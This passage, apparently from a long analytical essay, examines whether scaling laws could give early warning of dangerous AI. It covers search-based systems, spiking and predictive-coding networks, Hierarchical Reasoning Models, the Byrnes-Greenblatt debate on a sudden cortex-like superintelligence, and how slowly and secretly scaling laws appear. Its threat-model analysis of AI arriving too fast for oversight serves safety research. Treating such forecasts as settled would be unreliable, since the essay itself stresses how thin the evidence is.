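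A year later, the winning contest score was 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Contest entries have to run offline on limited hardware, so a forecast based on the search budget would have missed most of this gain. Much of it probably came from better base models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that used an open language model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on four processors, and scored 87.2% on the public leaderboard. The search budget does not include the compute used to train that model.

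Evolutionary code search applies similar loops to open problems. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best programs are changed further. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) varied the number of parallel threads from 2 to 20 on a single mathematical problem. More threads found good solutions sooner but used more compute in total. The experiment did not include a forecast to compare with these results.

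Performance is hard to plot on a scaling curve here, because the score is often that of the best solution found so far and may be close to an unknown limit. On one circle-packing problem, AlphaEvolve scored 2.63586 and its open-source successor *CodeEvolve* (2025) scored 2.63598, a difference of 0.005%. The resources needed to reach a fixed score are a more informative measure. On the same problem, a simpler version of CodeEvolve needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full version. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) compared its method with OpenEvolve, another open-source system, using three language models on two tasks. In five of the six comparisons, its method reached OpenEvolve's final quality for between a twentieth and a half of the cost of a full OpenEvolve run. In the sixth, it cost 39% more. The comparison somewhat favors AgenticEvolve, since OpenEvolve may have reached its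 final quality before the run ended.

Formal theorem proving has a cleaner measure, because software such as Lean checks every step of a proof. Here too, changes of method have replaced large amounts of search. *Seed-Prover* (2025) reports that its model needed the equivalent of 64 to 256 attempts to prove one International Mathematical Olympiad problem when it could revise proofs using Lean's error messages, and 8,192 when it could not. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) solved 93.0% of a standard test set with 2,048 attempts per problem, while the best earlier open system had solved 92.2% with 8,192.

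*OProver* (2026) plots the model's pass rate against the total number of attempts, using the best mix of fresh attempts and revisions at each budget. Each doubling of attempts raised the pass rate by less than the one before, though the gains shrank less on a harder test where the model still failed most problems. The curves describe budgets the researchers had already run, and because they chose the best mix after seeing the results, the curves overstate the pass rate a forecaster could count on.

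### Can one added rule shift the curve?

Forecasts of such systems are arguably fragile because adding one primitive, a basic operation in the grammar, can make a hard task easy. Finding a solution of length 9 with 10 choices per step requires searching 10^9 programs. If a new primitive replaces four of those steps, the length falls to 6 and the number of choices per step rises to 11. The search then covers 11^6, or about 1.8 million programs, which is about 560 times fewer. For tasks of length 9 that do not use the primitive, the search becomes 2.4 times larger.

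Silva proves, under fairly strict conditions, that each bit of knowledge built into a search of this kind saves at most one bit of searching, which means it at most halves the number of candidates. The example is consistent with that limit, since specifying four steps with ten options each takes 13.3 bits and saves 9.1. But the limit applies to one problem at a time, so a primitive worked out once can save 9 bits on every later task that uses it.

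*DreamCoder* (2020) automated the discovery of primitives. It alternated between solving tasks, adding recurring pieces of the solutions to a library, and training a network to guide the next search. Both the library and the network contributed substantially to its performance. *Neural-guided, Bidirectional Program Search for Abstraction and Reasoning* (2021) gave DreamCoder four primitives for turning, drawing and moving things on ARC-like grids, and DreamCoder built more general operations from them. These experiments show that libraries help, but they measured the library as a whole, so they give little evidence of how much one entry can do.

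Hand-written rules can matter as much. *Modelling Program Spaces in Program Synthesis with Constraints* (2025) added rules that exclude useless programs to four grammars, and their advantage over plain enumeration grew with the size of the program space. Hinnerichs and colleagues removed parts of their guide one at a time, keeping the search budget fixed. Removing the rule that compares a program's structure with the language model's suggestions reduced the number of text-editing tasks solved from 45.8 to 24.0 out of 100. With suggestions from a different language model, removing the same rule made little difference (51.4 to 47.2 out of 70), while removing another rule cut the score to 31.4. So one rule can nearly double performance, but its effect in one system does not reliably predict its effect in another.

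The most abrupt case comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* tested one model with two versions of the surrounding software. The standard version carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep. The other preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard software | Reasoning preserved |
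|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |

The score rose by 36 to 80 points while the cost fell. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same change for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's score went from 13.3% to 38.3% with about a sixth of the output tokens, according to the technology site Noqta. Arguably the model had the ability all along and the standard software hid it. Even so, a forecaster's curve based on the standard software would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

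Defenders of forecasting can reply that averages over many tasks stay smooth. If only 5% of tasks need a new primitive, adding it raises the average by at most about 5 points, and a long series of such additions would look like a steady trend. Consistent with this, Frieder credits a leading ARC system's performance to many complementary choices instead of any single component. GPT-6 Astra also wrote its own small libraries when ARC Prize let it run code, including separate solvers for mazes, combat and moving patrols in one game. If systems routinely add their own primitives, the combined effect may be a smooth trend.

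This reply holds when a system fails different tasks for different reasons. But every game in ARC-AGI-3 requires the player to remember what it has learned, so one change to memory moved the whole average. Not long before, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models, too close to zero to fit any curve. A dangerous ability may also depend on a single task, in which case there is nothing to average. In the invented example, a forecaster watching only the task of length 9 would have estimated that it required a billion programs until somebody added the primitive, and under two million from then on.

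## Brain-like learning systems

Researchers call AI systems brain-like for several unrelated reasons. Spiking networks imitate the signals of biological neurons, which either fire or stay silent. Predictive coding and other local learning rules change each connection using only nearby information, as the brain probably does. Small recurrent models such as the Hierarchical Reasoning Model are more loosely inspired by the brain's fast and slow processes. The term can also mean an algorithm equivalent to the human cortex, which nobody has built. Researchers have published measurements, some of them discouraging, for everything except the cortex algorithm, but the argument about warning is mostly about that algorithm.

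### Spiking language models

Neurons in a spiking network output only 0 or 1 at each step, rather than any number as in an ordinary artificial network. On chips designed for spiking networks, this can save a lot of energy. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (Saunders, Ren and He, October 2026) is the first isoFLOP study of a spiking language model. They trained 19 spiking models at four compute budgets, all based on RWKV, a recurrent design without ordinary attention. They also trained non-spiking RWKV models and transformers on the same text. The table shows the best loss they report at each budget.

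| Training compute (FLOP) | Transformer | RWKV | Spiking RWKV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^17 | 3.195 | 3.363 | 3.701 |
| 10^18 | 3.012 | 3.177 | 3.482 |
| 3 × 10^18 | 2.878 | 3.030 | 3.296 |
| 10^19 | 2.671 | 2.835 | 3.061 |

The scaling-law method worked here. The best model size grew with training compute C as C^0.556, close to the exponent of 0.49 that Hoffmann and colleagues found for transformers. The fitted curve predicted a loss of 2.74 at 10^20 FLOP, ten times the largest budget in the fit, and the actual run reached 2.76. The exponent is less certain, since it was 0.454 when Saunders and colleagues used only two budgets and 0.748 when they left the vocabulary tables out of the parameter count.

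The paper concludes that the extra loss from spiking falls steadily with scale, because the gap between the two RWKV models shrinks from 0.34 to 0.23. That conclusion depends on using the spiking losses in its table, which at the two middle budgets are about 0.04 higher than the minima fitted to the same runs. With the fitted minima, the gap falls from 0.34 to 0.26 to 0.23, then stays at 0.23. The spiking model is also not catching up with the transformer in compute. Interpolating between the transformer's losses shows that the spiking model needed about 14 times as much compute to match the transformer at 10^19 FLOP and about 17 times as much at 10^20.

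These figures include as much computation for a silent neuron as for an active one. In the best-trained models, only about 36% of neurons fired, so a suitable chip might run these models with far less computation than the FLOP count implies.

### Local learning rules

Saunders and colleagues trained their spiking models by backpropagation, the standard method, which measures the error at the network's output and works backwards through every layer to calculate the corrections. Many researchers consider this biologically implausible. In predictive coding, each layer instead predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer, and training reduces the mismatch between the predicted and actual activity.

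Innocenti, Achour and Buckley write in *μPC* (2025) that brain-like learning rules have "notoriously struggled to train very deep networks", which kept them from competing with backpropagation on large tasks. They found several instabilities that appear as predictive-coding networks get deeper. After correcting only some of these, they trained networks of up to 128 layers, though only on simple classification tasks. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) reports a network with 15 hidden layers that learned Tiny ImageNet, a reduced collection of labelled photographs. Earlier researchers had managed this only with hybrids that trained some layers by backpropagation.

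The full ImageNet collection followed in June 2026, when Kerjan, Høier and Scellier trained a ten-layer network on it (*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*). The network's top five predictions missed the correct label for 13.23% of images, compared with 12.2% for backpropagation. The researchers believe this is the first predictive-coding network at that scale.

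None of these studies fitted a scaling law, but they show how an early curve could have misled forecasters. Anyone who plotted accuracy against depth before 2025 would have concluded that the approach fails as networks grow. The main safety concern would be a learning rule that let networks learn much more than backpropagation does from the same compute, which none of these results shows. If a rule only matched backpropagation, it would be no great concern because the existing scaling curves would remain a fair guide.

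### What scaled in Hierarchical Reasoning Models

The company Sapient introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in June 2025. It has 27 million parameters and solves a puzzle by refining its answer over many steps, with a fast module for details and a slow one for the overall plan. Sapient reported that HRM scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, the original set of grid puzzles, after training on about 1,000 tasks. The brain-inspired part of the design is modest. Both modules are four-layer transformers, according to *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026).

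ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that, on hidden puzzles, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. When the testers replaced HRM's two modules with one ordinary transformer of the same size, the score stayed within about five percentage points of the original. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise reports that a version with only the fast module did about as well as the full model. The improvement came from an outer loop that feeds the model's answer back in for another attempt. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled it. The model still reached 31% when it trained only on the worked examples of the test puzzles, so most of the score also came from that training.

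Making these models bigger has not reliably helped. The Tiny Recursive Model, a successor with about 7 million parameters, scored around 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. Its creator, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, reports in *Less is More* (2025) that adding layers made it generalise worse. Cutting it from four layers to two, and repeating them more times to compensate, raised its accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles from 79.5% to 87.4%. She thinks the larger versions probably did worse because there was too little training data.

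Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, retrained HRM and two successors under matched conditions. Larger models did better only on some kinds of puzzle, and details of training mattered far more than size. One such detail is how far back through the repeated steps the corrections go. On arithmetic puzzles with unfamiliar target numbers, one setting gave 71% accuracy and another 18%, although both used the same number of steps. The worse setting did slightly better on familiar targets, so a forecaster who measured only those would have picked the wrong setting. A plot of score against model size would have shown little of the effect of these training details.

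The recursive models' strengths are also narrow. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) reports that every large reasoning model it tested scored 0% on the hard Sudoku puzzles, but that recent large models scored well above all the recursive ones on ARC-AGI, with Gemini 3 Pro at 75.0% on the first set.

### From puzzles to language

Results on language are more encouraging but cover few sizes. In *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers*, Han (2026) trained an HRM-style language model with 1.2 billion parameters. With equal settings, its loss was 4.90, against 4.70 for a transformer. With separately tuned settings, its loss was lower than the transformer's (4.31 against 4.54), but this comparison used only one trial of each model. A model of the same size that repeated one block, with no fast and slow modules, never reached a loss below about 7.6.

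The approach therefore seemed not to work at all without one component. But a month later, *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported that a looped transformer of similar size, without the two modules, generally beat an ordinary transformer of the same size. Han's simpler model probably did badly because of a poor training recipe.

Wang and colleagues, most of them at Sapient, trained an HRM with 1 billion parameters on 40 billion distinct tokens for about $1,500. It performed about as well as open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, which used an estimated 96 to 432 times as much compute. They also changed the training objective so that the model learned to predict only answers, and let it read each question in both directions. The table shows how each change affected scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, at equal compute.

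| Training method | Transformer | HRM |
|---|---|---|
| Predict questions and answers | 40.6% | 43.7% |
| Predict answers only | 47.7% | 50.6% |
| Predict answers only, read questions in both directions | 53.2% | 60.7% |

The brain-inspired architecture added between 3 and 8 points, and the other changes added 13 to 17. Much of the training data consisted of synthetic answers, including solutions from reasoning models with the reasoning removed. The compute comparison leaves out the compute used to train the models that wrote these answers, as with the small models distilled from R1.

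Wang and colleagues tested only two sizes of HRM on language. Going from 0.6 billion to 1 billion parameters, with twice the compute, raised the score on school mathematics from 78.4% to 84.5% and on harder mathematics from 50.3% to 56.2%. This is encouraging, but two sizes are too few to test a scaling curve. The Tiny Recursive Model's design did not scale in the same way, because its training became unstable at 1 billion parameters.

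### A dated prediction

*I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments*, published in mid-2025 by the forum user testingthewaters, gave a probability of about 75% that this line of research would lead to the release of a model with language abilities at least equal to GPT-4's before 1 February 2026. The model would have a tenth to a hundredth of GPT-4's parameters, or fewer, and would not be an adapted or distilled transformer. Testingthewaters also expected it to learn continuously while in use, and named Sapient as a likely source.

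The author argued that HRM had matched far larger models on ARC with thousands of times fewer parameters, so it could still improve a great deal even if its scaling eventually stalled. Other readers pointed out that HRM had shown no results in language, and a prediction market put the chance at 12% and later 9%. After ARC Prize published its tests, the author wrote that the concrete predictions had become less likely but was still concerned about this kind of research more broadly.

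*2025 in AI predictions* marked the forecast false on 2 January 2026, and the forecast's author objected that it had a month left to run. No model that met the conditions seems to have appeared in that month. Sapient's HRM-Text came out in May, more than three months after the deadline. It easily met the size condition, but its MMLU score of 60.7% was far below the 86.4% OpenAI reported for GPT-4 in 2023. It also had a context limit of 4,096 tokens and did not keep learning after training.

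The author correctly predicted which company would try to apply HRM to language, but the predicted date for matching GPT-4 was far too early. The forecast was based on puzzle scores from a model of one size, so there was no scaling curve to support it.

### How a law could exist and give no warning

Byrnes is thinking of something more powerful than any of these systems. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, to come from an undiscovered learning algorithm like that of the human cortex. He thinks this algorithm is fairly simple, because the cortex is largely one repeated pattern and its design has to fit, along with the rest of the body's, in a genome of about 25,000 genes. He guesses that one consumer gaming GPU could train a human-level system from scratch.

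He also estimates that the required compute is a thousandth of what developers were using for language models in 2022. His reference point is GPT-4, which used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so his estimate is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Largest run in the fit for spiking models | 10^19 |
| Largest spiking model | 10^20 |
| HRM-Text | 10^21 |
| Byrnes's estimate for human-level AI | about 2 × 10^22 |
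| GPT-4 | about 2 × 10^25 |

If Byrnes is right, useful small runs would already be close to dangerous scale. He estimates that a dangerous run would need only about 20 times the compute of HRM-Text, which would cost around $30,000 at the same price per FLOP. Researchers could fit a curve to runs of up to 2 × 10^20 FLOP and extrapolate 100-fold, which Zheng and colleagues managed for game-playing agents. But the group that made the forecast could also afford the dangerous run, which Byrnes expects to take perhaps a couple of weeks. He thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could carry out such a run once the method was known, and a warning would have to reach all of them.

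Even if the dangerous run needed a lot of compute, researchers might have nothing relevant to fit until the design was nearly finished. Byrnes starts counting his 0 to 30 person-years when the new paradigm first does something impressive that language models can't, such as useful research or opening up a large new market. Before that, on his view, the design would lack some essential part. Researchers could train the incomplete design at many sizes and get a smooth curve, but the curve would describe a weak system. Adding the missing part would change the recipe, so the old curve would no longer apply. Byrnes even allows that a single training run could be both the first to do anything impressive and the first to reach superintelligence.

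Another commenter on the essay disputes that all the parts have to come together at once, arguing that evolution improves things in small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many innovations that were each useful on their own. A different commenter replies that engineers may not add the parts in the order evolution did. People developed the steam engine gradually, but someone who copied a modern one piece by piece might find that it did nothing until the last piece was in place.

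A system that kept learning while in use would also be harder to measure. Byrnes points out that it might fail a test and later work out how to do the task. A curve fitted to test scores at the end of training would miss whatever it learned afterwards.

### Greenblatt's reply and the evidence from Go

Greenblatt expects a weaker version to come first. It might need a thousand times more compute than a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, while already doing better than them at some specific tasks. Developers would run it in the data centres they had built for language models. He expects somebody to train a system that automates big parts of AI research, using a large cluster, more than a year before anyone could train superintelligence on a gaming GPU. He also doubts that a simple core means quick progress. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of a language model,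 but getting from there to current models took years.

He thinks developers would combine the new paradigm with language models or train it partly to imitate people, even if the brain does little of this. They would do this to get useful results sooner, and it would also make progress more gradual. HRM-Text partly fits this expectation, because Sapient built it from transformer blocks and trained it partly on other models' answers. But it isn't the cortex-like algorithm that the two men disagree about.

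Byrnes had compared his scenario to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human player and then very little more to become strongly superhuman. Greenblatt tried to measure that last stretch using AlphaGo Zero, a closely related Go program. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, its Elo rating rose from 2,400, roughly that of the thousandth-best human, to 4,000, somewhat above the best human. Assuming that 100,000 to a million people play Go seriously, it gained about 1.9 standard deviations of human playing strength with less than a threefold increase in compute.

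That is about 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute. Greenblatt thinks this rate is too high, because the network was not the best size for each stage and the learning rate falls during a run, which makes late progress look faster. The rating rose at a rate of about 3,800 points per tenfold increase in compute, whereas the best agents in Jones's Hex experiments gained about 500. The games are different, but such a large gap supports Greenblatt's caution about measuring within one run.

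He settles on a gain of 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. A skilled player is about 2 standard deviations above the median, and he puts strongly superhuman play at 7.5, so the program has to gain 5.5 to get from one to the other. He estimates that this takes 30 to 300 times more compute. For AI in general, he expects a slower rate of about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase when systems are close to the best humans. The multiples below are calculated from these rates.

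| Standard deviations gained per tenfold increase in compute | Extra compute from skilled to strongly superhuman |
|---|---|
| 4 | 24 times |
| 2 | about 560 times |
| 1.2 | about 38,000 times |

Whether such a multiple leaves time for a warning depends on how much compute the skilled version needs. If it trained on one GPU, a company could rent 300 GPUs and reach the dangerous scale almost at once. If it took 10^26 FLOP, the same multiple would mean 3 × 10^28 FLOP, and Greenblatt expects the supply of chips to limit growth on that scale. So the estimate from Go answers Byrnes only if the new paradigm needs a great deal of compute when it first works. Even then, a forecaster would have to track improvements in the algorithm as well as compute, since each improvement would lower the dangerous scale and change the curve.

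### Byrnes's rejoinder and what remains unsupported

Byrnes accepts that weaker versions will exist, but claims they will do nothing language models can't already do, so nobody will take them as a warning. He doubts that developers could smooth the transition by adding imitation. He argues that automatically repeating whatever others said in the same situation would hinder a person's understanding. He expects a system that relied on imitation to be no better than a language model. He is also sceptical about adding other parts of the brain's design to language models, because he thinks the cortex is what matters and that AI researchers already know about the rest.

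Greenblatt answers that people do learn from imitation, whatever it is called, and that language models apply skills from their training text to new situations rather than simply repeating the text. Byrnes suggests a different comparison, in which language models are like the Go programs before AlphaGo and the new paradigm is like AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt replies that, in that case, language models would first automate a large share of human work, and the new paradigm would then take a year or two and enormous computing resources to overtake people, which is very different from a breakthrough on a single GPU.

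Byrnes doesn't base his two most important numbers on measurements. His estimate of one GPU comes, by his own account, largely from his opinions about which computations the brain performs. His estimate of 0 to 30 person-years is based mainly on his belief in a simple core of intelligence. The human brain shows that a powerful learning algorithm exists, but not that researchers would find all its parts at nearly the same time. Byrnes also assumes, without argument, that language models will never reach superintelligence, though Greenblatt says his own case doesn't depend much on them doing so.

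Greenblatt has no evidence that an early version would be good enough to attract attention, or that developers could usefully combine an unknown algorithm with language models. He says that nearly all paradigms allow imitation, but gives no test of this for brain-like learning. His only measured rate of progress comes from one board game, and he defers his justification for the slower general rate to a later essay. Nobody has a version of the cortex algorithm, weak or strong, to train at several sizes, so researchers have no measurements that would settle the matter.

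## How long scaling laws take to appear after a paradigm's debut

Many paradigms, unlike the cortex algorithm, already have fitted scaling curves. The papers' dates show that these curves usually took years to appear after a paradigm's debut, although optimists sometimes say researchers produced them quickly.

A paradigm's debut here means the first public demonstration that it works on a task people care about. A law counts as fitted once somebody publishes a formula with numbers in it, and as checked once somebody compares its predictions with results not used in the fit. A trend without a formula doesn't count as a fitted law. For example, *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) reports that more compute gave better images across 12 models, but a developer can't use such a trend to predict how much better the next model will be, as Zholus and colleagues point out about similar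 work on robots.

*Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas and colleagues, 2022) tested its mixture-of-experts law only by leaving out one result at a time. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) used a harder test, fitting a new law without the best fifth of its models and then predicting those models' results with a typical error of 0.019. For image generators, *Scaling Laws for Diffusion Transformers* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2024) fitted a law to runs of up to 6 × 10^18 FLOP and correctly predicted the loss of one at 1.5 × 10^21, an extrapolation ratio of 250, compared with 100 for Zheng and colleagues' work on game-playing agents. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) did the same for looped language models, but only at model sizes it had already used.

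OpenAI checked the transformer law with GPT-3, whose loss stayed close to the trend for another two orders of magnitude of compute. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai tested extrapolations for vision transformers in 2022. The table gives the first system of each kind and the earliest scaling laws found in a search, so some true lags may be shorter.

| Paradigm | Debut | First fitted law | First checked law | Months to fitted law | Months to checked law |
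|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mixture-of-experts | January 2017 | Clark and colleagues, February 2022 | Krajewski and colleagues, February 2024 | 61 | 85 |
| Transformer | June 2017 | Kaplan and colleagues, January 2020 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 31 | 35 |
| AlphaZero | December 2017 | Jones, April 2021 | Jones, April 2021 | 40 | 40 |
| Looped language models | July 2018 | Prairie and colleagues, April 2026 | Prairie and colleagues, April 2026 | 93 | 93 |
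| Image diffusion | June 2020 | Liang and colleagues, October 2024 | Liang and colleagues, October 2024 | 52 | 52 |
| Vision transformer | October 2020 | Zhai and colleagues, June 2021 | Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, September 2022 | 8 | 23 |
| Diffusion language models | July 2021 | Plaid, May 2023 | von Rütte and colleagues, December 2025 | 22 | 53 |
| JEPA models | January 2023 | Zholus and colleagues, October 2026 | Zholus and colleagues, October 2026 | 45 | 45 |
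| Reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning | September 2024 | Tan and colleagues, September 2025 | Khatri and colleagues, October 2025 | 12 | 13 |

JEPA models, such as V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA, learn by predicting a network's internal representation of an image or video rather than the pixels.

The median lag after a paradigm's debut is 40 months to a fitted scaling law and 45 months to a checked one. Scaling laws appeared quickly for the vision transformer and the reasoning models, but not for most of the others.

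### Choosing the debut

The delay depends heavily on which system counts as the debut. The first looped language model in the table is the Universal Transformer of July 2018, which did well at translation. But Geiping and colleagues trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters as a general language model only in February 2025. The same scaling law appeared 93 months after the Universal Transformer and 14 months after the 2025 model.

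Three other long lags also shrink if they are counted from a later debut. The lag for mixture-of-experts models is 20 months from GShard, Google's translation model with 600 billion parameters. The lag for image diffusion is 22 months from the diffusion transformer, and the lag for JEPA models is 16 months from the first robots that planned with V-JEPA 2. Choosing an earlier debut lengthens a lag. The idea of diffusion dates from 2015, but the table counts from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) because that paper says nobody had yet shown that diffusion could produce high-quality samples.

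Later debut dates are arguably more relevant to safety, because a paradigm that nobody is scaling up is unlikely to become dangerous. But people can recognise them only in hindsight, and choosing a debut date shortly before the scaling law appeared guarantees a short lag.

### Has the lag shortened?

The four paradigms that appeared before 2020 took between 31 and 93 months to get a fitted scaling law, and the five since then took between 8 and 52. This difference is weak evidence of progress, because few researchers were looking for such laws before Kaplan and colleagues published theirs in January 2020. Counting from that date, mixture-of-experts models took 25 months, AlphaZero 15 and looped models 75, which is not clearly slower than the recent paradigms.

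The recent cases are also biased towards short lags. A paradigm that appeared in September 2024 can be in the table only if somebody fitted a law within 27 months. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model appeared in June 2025 and still seems to have no published law, so it is not in the table. With nine cases and such uncertain debut dates, there is no good evidence of a trend.

### First laws that later work corrected

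Recommendations based on the first public scaling law were often wrong, and in four cases the correction took about two years. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the recommended size of language models 26 months after Kaplan's paper. Krajewski and colleagues overturned Clark's conclusion that mixture-of-experts models lose their advantage at large sizes 24 months after it was published. They estimated that a dense model needs 20 times as much compute to match a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 FLOP, and more than 40 times as much above 10^25. Nie and colleagues first posted their estimate of a sixteenfold compute gap for diffusion language models in October 2024, and Wang and colleagues revised it 24 months later.

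*Abra* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026) corrected the image law after 22 months. Using runs of up to about 10^22 FLOP, it found that model size and data should grow at the same rate, whereas Liang and colleagues had recommended growing the model faster. Following the earlier advice would leave large models with too little training data, which Chickering and colleagues found far more harmful than too much. The first mixture-of-experts law would have given a bad warning, but a correction does not always mean this, since Liang and colleagues had forecast the loss accurately.

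### What causes the delay

Sometimes researchers have no recipe that trains reliably. For example, a looped model repeatedly multiplies its internal state by a learned matrix. If that matrix enlarges the state by 20% on each pass, the state is about 18 times as large after 16 passes. Prairie and colleagues found that the matrices learned in failed runs enlarged the state, and they designed a matrix that always shrinks it. Of five learning rates, a standard looped model trained successfully at one, a version with extra normalisation at two, and the new design at all five. Zholus and colleagues had a similar problem with the V-JEPA 2 encoder.

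Other paradigms train well but lack a good measure of model quality. A JEPA model that also trains its own encoder can reduce its loss by giving every image nearly the same description, without learning anything useful. In November 2025, 34 months after the first such model, Balestriero and LeCun published *LeJEPA*, which offers what they call the first practical loss for choosing between models without a separate labelled test. Zholus and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the encoder fixed.

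Image diffusion had a usable loss, but it was noisy. In one model Chickering and colleagues trained, the random variation between batches of images was four to seven times larger than the improvement over 10,000 steps. They solved this by measuring the loss of a running average of the model's parameters. They also found that common scores for image quality imply different ways to allocate compute. Two of the scores implied growing the data faster than the model, and two implied the reverse.

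The cost of experiments matters most for reasoning models. Khatri and colleagues used 400,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $800,000 at $2 an hour, and the actual rate for their chips was probably higher. They write that the reliance on large experiments shuts out most academic researchers, and their own work was largely a Meta project. By contrast, a group centred on the University of Warsaw produced the 2024 mixture-of-experts law from just over 100 runs, and Jones published the AlphaZero law alone.

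High costs cannot explain the 52 months for image diffusion. Epoch AI puts the cost of 3 × 10^24 FLOP at about $6 million. At that price, Liang's largest run would have cost about $3,000, and the small runs much less. Li, Zou and colleagues blame expensive training for the difficulty of comparing image models in *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), but researchers can start a scaling law with small models. In February 2021, researchers had already drawn a power law through the image quality of four small diffusion models, though they called the results preliminary.

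A likelier reason is that developers didn't need a scaling law. Image generators took little enough compute that developers could train one, look at its pictures and train another. Tencent fitted its own law when building a large video generator, using models with between 92 million and 6.6 billion parameters, and used it to choose the generator's size (*HunyuanVideo*, 2024). If this is right, researchers may be slow to fit a law for any new paradigm that needs little compute, which is the kind Byrnes worries about.

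### What happened before the first law

A long lag does little harm if nobody scales up the paradigm in the meantime. The next table shows how far each paradigm had been scaled up before anyone published a scaling law for it.

| Paradigm | Before the first fitted law |
|---|---|
| Sparse mixture-of-experts | Google had trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters |
| Transformer | Google was using one in web search |
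| AlphaZero | It already played chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level |
| Looped language models | Research models only |
| Image diffusion | Millions of people were using commercial generators |
| Vision transformer | Mostly research models |
| Diffusion language models | Research models only, but a company was selling one before the first checked law |
| JEPA models | Research models, including some that controlled robots |
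| Reasoning models | Several companies were selling them |

The paradigms that mattered most commercially were in large-scale use before researchers fitted scaling laws to them. This may be partly because success attracts the researchers who fit the laws. That would be bad for early warning, because outsiders would start measuring a paradigm only after developers had begun to scale it up. None of these systems was dangerous enough for the delay to matter, but a future one might be.

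Reasoning models had one of the shortest lags between debut and scaling law, but they still changed a great deal in that time. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and announced its successor, o3, that December. In May 2025, with o3 already on sale, Epoch AI knew of no rigorous research on scaling laws for reasoning training. It relied partly on OpenAI charts that showed roughly log-linear progress, and it had to infer what kind of compute they measured. OpenAI may have had its own scaling law by then.

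Epoch AI concluded that o3 used ten times as much compute for reasoning training as o1, which had come out in full four months earlier. It also estimated that DeepSeek used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP for the equivalent stage of R1, while the largest training runs of any kind exceeded 10^26 FLOP. At a tenfold increase every four months, a developer could close that gap in about nine months. The first checked law appeared 13 months after the paradigm's debut. Its longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, as many as DeepSeek had already used for an early version of R1, though the law's run was on faster chips. So the law came months after developers had reached roughly the scale it described, too late to forecast it.

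### Automated experiments

AI systems that run experiments could shorten the lag, since fitting a scaling law takes many similar training runs that somebody has to set up and watch. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs.

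AI agents would help less with the other causes of delay. Finding a stable recipe or a good measure can take months of research, and OpenAI does not expect a fully automated AI researcher until March 2028. The agents succeeded at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models, and reinforcement learning needs such code because the model generates many answers during training. Agents also wouldn't make a 400,000-GPU-hour study affordable. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, so outsiders might fall further behind.

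The same agents would also help developers scale up. Suppose a law takes 12 months to appear and developers use ten times more compute every four months. Compute then grows a thousandfold before the law is ready. If agents make both processes twice as fast, compute still grows a thousandfold, but in six months. Chip supply could slow the scale-up more than it slows small experiments, in which case automation would help forecasters find the law before compute had grown as much. But agents might also find better recipes, and each one would make the existing curve outdated.

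## Secrecy about scaling results at leading companies

The lags in the previous section end on the date a scaling law was published. A developer may have a scaling law for a new paradigm long before anyone outside hears of it, and a forecast is a warning only to the people who have it. The fourth premise of the optimistic argument holds only if the result reaches rival companies, governments and anyone else who might need to act.

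### From published constants to axes without numbers

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published the exponents, coefficients and methods for their early language-model scaling laws in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind did the same in 2022. Researchers at one company could therefore find and correct a mistake made at another.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 plotted the model's predicted and actual loss, but gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's own. OpenAI withheld the model's size and training compute, citing competition and safety. Readers could therefore see that the forecast had worked but could not use the curve to make their own.

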